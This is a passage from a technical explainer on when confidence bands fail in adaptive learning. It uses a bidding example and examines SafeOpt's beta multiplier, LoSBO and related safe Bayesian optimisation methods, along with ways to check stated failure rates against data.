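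A stated bound can be false because it relies on a wrong assumption about the shape of the curve, such as a limit on the slope of F when F jumps between two tested bids.

Another cause is a width multiplier that people choose out of habit, as most users of the SafeOpt algorithm described below do.

Old data can also stop being relevant. Suppose the rival in the running example bids 0.2 or 0.55 for 10,000 auctions and then raises its higher bid from 0.55 to 0.60. The DKW band puts the win rate of a 0.55 bid at 98.6% or more, but after the switch that bid wins only half the time. A bidder who sees every rival bid and adds the new ones to the old keeps bidding 0.55 for about 2,860 more auctions, losing about 0.175 in each, or 500 in total.

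A rival may change its bids in response to the bidder's own policy. If the rival sees the bidder always winning with 0.55, it can move to 0.56, and move again when the bidder follows. Records from before the bidder arrived don't include these reactions.

The last cause is treating adaptively collected samples as independent. A learner drops an option after bad luck and keeps playing it after good luck, so bad luck is more likely to remain in the final average. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of this effect for the optimistic UCB1 rule. If k options tie for best and rewards have standard deviation σ, each one's average is too low by about

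(1 − 1/k) × σ/√(2 ln T)

standard errors after T rounds. With two options, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.12 standard errors. A one-sided 5% test of whether an option falls below its true value then gives a false alarm about 6.3% of the time. A million rounds reduce the bias only to about 0.10.

The error can be larger if the analyst also uses the data to decide what to test. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) describes analyses in which the same results determine where to sample, which regions to compare and whether the difference is significant. Its correction computes the probability of the result given the first two choices, and needs assumptions only about the noise.

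How much this matters in practice varies. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) reports that intervals for independent data often have much lower coverage than stated when the policy is adaptive. But in one set of simulations in *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026), the lowest coverage of standard 95% intervals, computed once at the end of the trial, was 94% or 95% under all four ways of allocating subjects. One possible reason for the difference is that, in Wang and colleagues' formula, the bias shrinks as a rule explores more. The time-uniform bands described earlier avoid the problem because they hold at whatever sample size the learner reaches.

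### The SafeOpt rule

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a system by trial and error while avoiding settings that might cause harm. An engineer might use it to improve a drone's controller without crashing the drone. Yanan Sui and colleagues published the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. Researchers have used versions of it to tune quadrotors, walking robots and deep brain stimulation.

The user supplies a performance threshold h, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit L on how fast performance can change from one setting to another. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

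1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives an estimate m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for every setting x. The lower limit is m(x) − βs(x) and the upper limit is m(x) + βs(x).
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if its distance from some safe setting x, multiplied by L, is no more than x's lower limit minus h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could be the best and those that could lead to new safe settings.
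4. Try whichever of these has the widest interval.

SafeOpt is therefore conservative about safety and optimistic about which settings might be best. Its safety guarantee requires the intervals to hold for every setting in every round, which depends on the multiplier β. One valid choice is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R measures the noise, λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, K is the matrix of similarities between the settings tried so far, and δ is the allowed failure probability. B is a limit on the complexity of the true function. Mathematicians measure this complexity by the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is larger for functions with bigger or more rapid swings.

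The user has to supply B because s(x) depends on where the trials were, not on their results. The intervals do not widen automatically if the function turns out to be rougher than expected.

### What happens with a multiplier of 2

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaces this formula with a rule of thumb, and they cite published work that sets β to 2, 3 or 4. SafeOpt needs a band that holds everywhere and in every round, whereas two standard deviations gives a 95% interval for one normally distributed quantity. If the true norm is 10, the formula gives a β above 10.

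To test the usual value of 2, Fiedler and colleagues drew 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and generated 10,000 noisy data sets from each. The band missed part of the function in 27% of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. This spread suggests that the band nearly always failed for some functions and rarely failed for others.

A band can miss the function without leading to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. The table shows the share of runs with at least one unsafe trial. The middle three rows use the formula for β with different values of B and δ = 1%. Final performance is how far the function's value at the chosen setting is from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

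| Method | Never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate is below the stated 1%, but the rate for one function is 13 times higher than stated. The worst case matters because the guarantee applies to each function separately. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that an adversary could even choose the function, as long as its norm is within the limit. Someone tuning one machine has only one function, so a low average over other machines does not protect that machine.

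The correct norm bound B prevents safety violations, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive B from the kind of knowledge they usually have. Guessing high is safe but often leaves SafeOpt unable to try anything new.

According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), most practical applications still set β to a constant. The review also cites an application in which wrong Gaussian process settings led to safety violations.

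### Ways to avoid guessing the norm

LoSBO, the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative. It assumes that the noise is never larger than E and that performance changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a trial at x gives the result y, the true performance at x is at least y − E, so a setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h.

This holds with certainty if E and L are correct. The Gaussian process now only helps choose which safe setting to try, so a poor β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Engineers can often estimate L from physics or a simulator, but no value of L is high enough if performance can jump. The experiments took L from the true function and added 10%, so they do not show what happens when L is too low.

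The choice of kernel can also invalidate the original method. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with the true norm but set the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the function is assumed to vary, four times too long. About a tenth of runs were unsafe. The paper gives 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right because the overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate.

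Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far and set B to one of the largest norms among them. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two (1%), while their settings allow about 10%. The guarantee assumes that the true function is a random draw from the same source as the generated ones. As they acknowledge, their method replaces a guess about the norm with a prior belief about the function.

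Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. They generate many functions consistent with the data and use the lowest and highest values at each setting as the band. The generated functions can include jumps if the user expects them. In one example, the standard method needed 21,338 functions, and a version that checks how many of them determine the band needed 1,877 in total. They tuned a real pendulum in 20 rounds without an unsafe trial. But the guarantee allows a 10% chance of failure in each round, which adds up to more than 100% over 20 rounds, so it guarantees almost nothing about the whole run.

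Other work improves the formula. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the error caused by noise from the error caused by too little exploration. Their bounds cover correlated noise and several kinds of non-Gaussian noise, but the norm limit B must still be known.

A method can also have a valid guarantee whose conditions its users do not meet. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its formal guarantee can require a large number of samples, while far fewer gave safe policies in practice. Those results are evidence about the cases tested, but they don't prove that so few samples will give a safe policy in another case.

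### Compare the band with new data

The simplest check is to build the band from earlier data and compare it with later data. Splitting the records at random would mix old and new observations and hide any drift.

The new data have their own sampling error, and with 1,000 observations in each part, both DKW widths are 0.043. A gap of more than 0.086 between the two empirical CDFs at any point means that at least one band is wrong or the distribution has changed. After the rival switches from 0.55 to 0.60, the gap is about 0.5.

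The comparison has to cover the whole curve. If a band misses the truth at 5% of points in every sample, its average coverage is 95%, but its uniform coverage is zero. The optimizer's curse also makes the decision-maker more likely to choose a point where the band is too high.

A good result on held-out data is weaker evidence than a bad one, because held-out data have the same gaps as the data used to compute the band. The Avazu advertising records described earlier had this problem.

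### Compare promised and realised payoff

Running the policy reveals errors that don't show up in old records, such as failing to predict how rivals react. The results should be compared with the conservative forecast, because the optimizer's curse tends to make the plain forecast for the chosen policy too high, even when the forecasting method is sound.

Suppose the bidder wrongly believes that a bid of 0.50 wins every auction, with an error allowance of 0.05. If this were true, the bid would lose at most 5% of auctions, and the chance of five or more losses in 20 auctions would be at most about 0.3%. In fact the bid loses half the time, so 20 auctions have a 99% chance of producing five or more losses and exposing the error. Those auctions cost the bidder about 4 in total compared with the best bid.

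### Count violations against the stated rate

A whole run counts as one trial, even if it has 20 rounds, because a time-uniform band with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of failing at least once during the run. One run provides very little evidence. At 95% confidence, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and it takes 299 such runs to support a claim that the rate is at most 1%.

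Suppose a company runs 100 independent campaigns, each with a band that should fail at most 5% of the time. On average, at most five bands should fail, but more could fail by chance.

| Failures in 100 campaigns | Chance of at least this many if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 6 | 38% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 12 | 0.4% |

Six failures are consistent with the stated rate, but 12 are strong evidence against it. After 12 failures, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 6% to 20%.

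Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the company rejects the band only after ten or more failures in 100, it will miss a true failure rate of 10% nearly half the time. Valid bands also usually fail much less often than their limit allows, as the DKW band does in the running example. Four failures in 100 would therefore be suspicious for a band of this type, even though they are within the 5% limit.

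A company that checks the failure count after every campaign needs a test that allows for repeated looks, and it can use the imagined gambler from the earlier bands. The gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and multiplies it by 3 after each failure and by 17/19 after each clean campaign. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the game is fair, so the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Twelve failures in 100 campaigns bring the fortune to about 30, which is enough to reject the band, while ten bring it to only about 2.7.

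Counting results from different problems together can hide a failure on one of them. In the table for SafeOpt, β = 2 would pass a 5% test on average but fail badly on the worst function. Noise can also distort the count by making a safe setting look unsafe. If the true performance is just above the threshold, nearly half of the readings may fall below it. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise allowance in LoSBO to avoid such false alarms.

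### Plant an atom or a drift

In a simulation the truth is known, so you can count how often the bound fails and choose difficult cases. The simulation should run the whole procedure, including how the policy collects its data, because several of the errors above arise during data collection.

Planting an atom means putting some probability on a single value between two tested points. Suppose a bidder wants never to make a bid with an expected profit below 0.30, and uses LoSBO's rule with exact measurements. The bidder assumes that L is 2, which is twice the steepest slope of the profit curve away from the jump. The first bid is 0.60, which earns 0.40. The rule allows a move to 0.55, which earns 0.45, and then to 0.50, because 0.45 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.35. But a bid of 0.50 actually earns 0.25, which is below the bidder's limit. The rule is safe for moves that stay on one side of the jump, but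 not for moves that cross it.

A tester can plant a drift by changing the distribution partway through, then measure how long the procedure takes to react. In the example where the rival moves to 0.60, the bidder could raise an alarm after three losses in any 20 auctions. At the old loss rate of at most 1.4%, any given 20 auctions would trigger it about 0.2% of the time. After the change, three losses take six auctions on average, so the bidder's total loss before the alarm is about 1 instead of 500.

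### When a check fails

The first response is to return to an action whose safety does not depend on the failed band, such as bidding 0, using the old controller settings or giving the standard treatment. The SOOPER algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the step and then following a known safe policy. If the total would reach the budget, it switches to the safe policy immediately. Its guarantee assumes that the model's error band contains the truth, so a false band can delay the switch. A separate alarm based on observed violations would cover that case.

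If the band is roughly right but too narrow, one can widen it and repeat the simulations until the failure rate is acceptable. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead adjusts SafeOpt's multiplier during the run, using feedback on past violations to keep their rate near a target. In one of its experiments the target is 30% over 50 rounds, which could be acceptable for a robot that survives a fall but not for treating a patient.

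If the model class is wrong, the band needs extra width to cover the mismatch. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) gives a valid wider band when the user can certify how far the true function may lie from the model class. Near an unseen jump, this distance may be as large as the jump, and a band that wide rules out most settings.

After a drift, it is better to discard the old data and explore again. This is easy for a bidder, because each test loses only a little profit. In a safety problem, the learner may explore only where it still has good reason to expect no harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that this region cannot grow unless data from inside it also give information about the outside, which requires an assumption of continuity.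 If that assumption failed the check, the operator has to stay with the known safe settings until a simulator or a physical argument supports new ones, or until someone accepts the risk of a violation.
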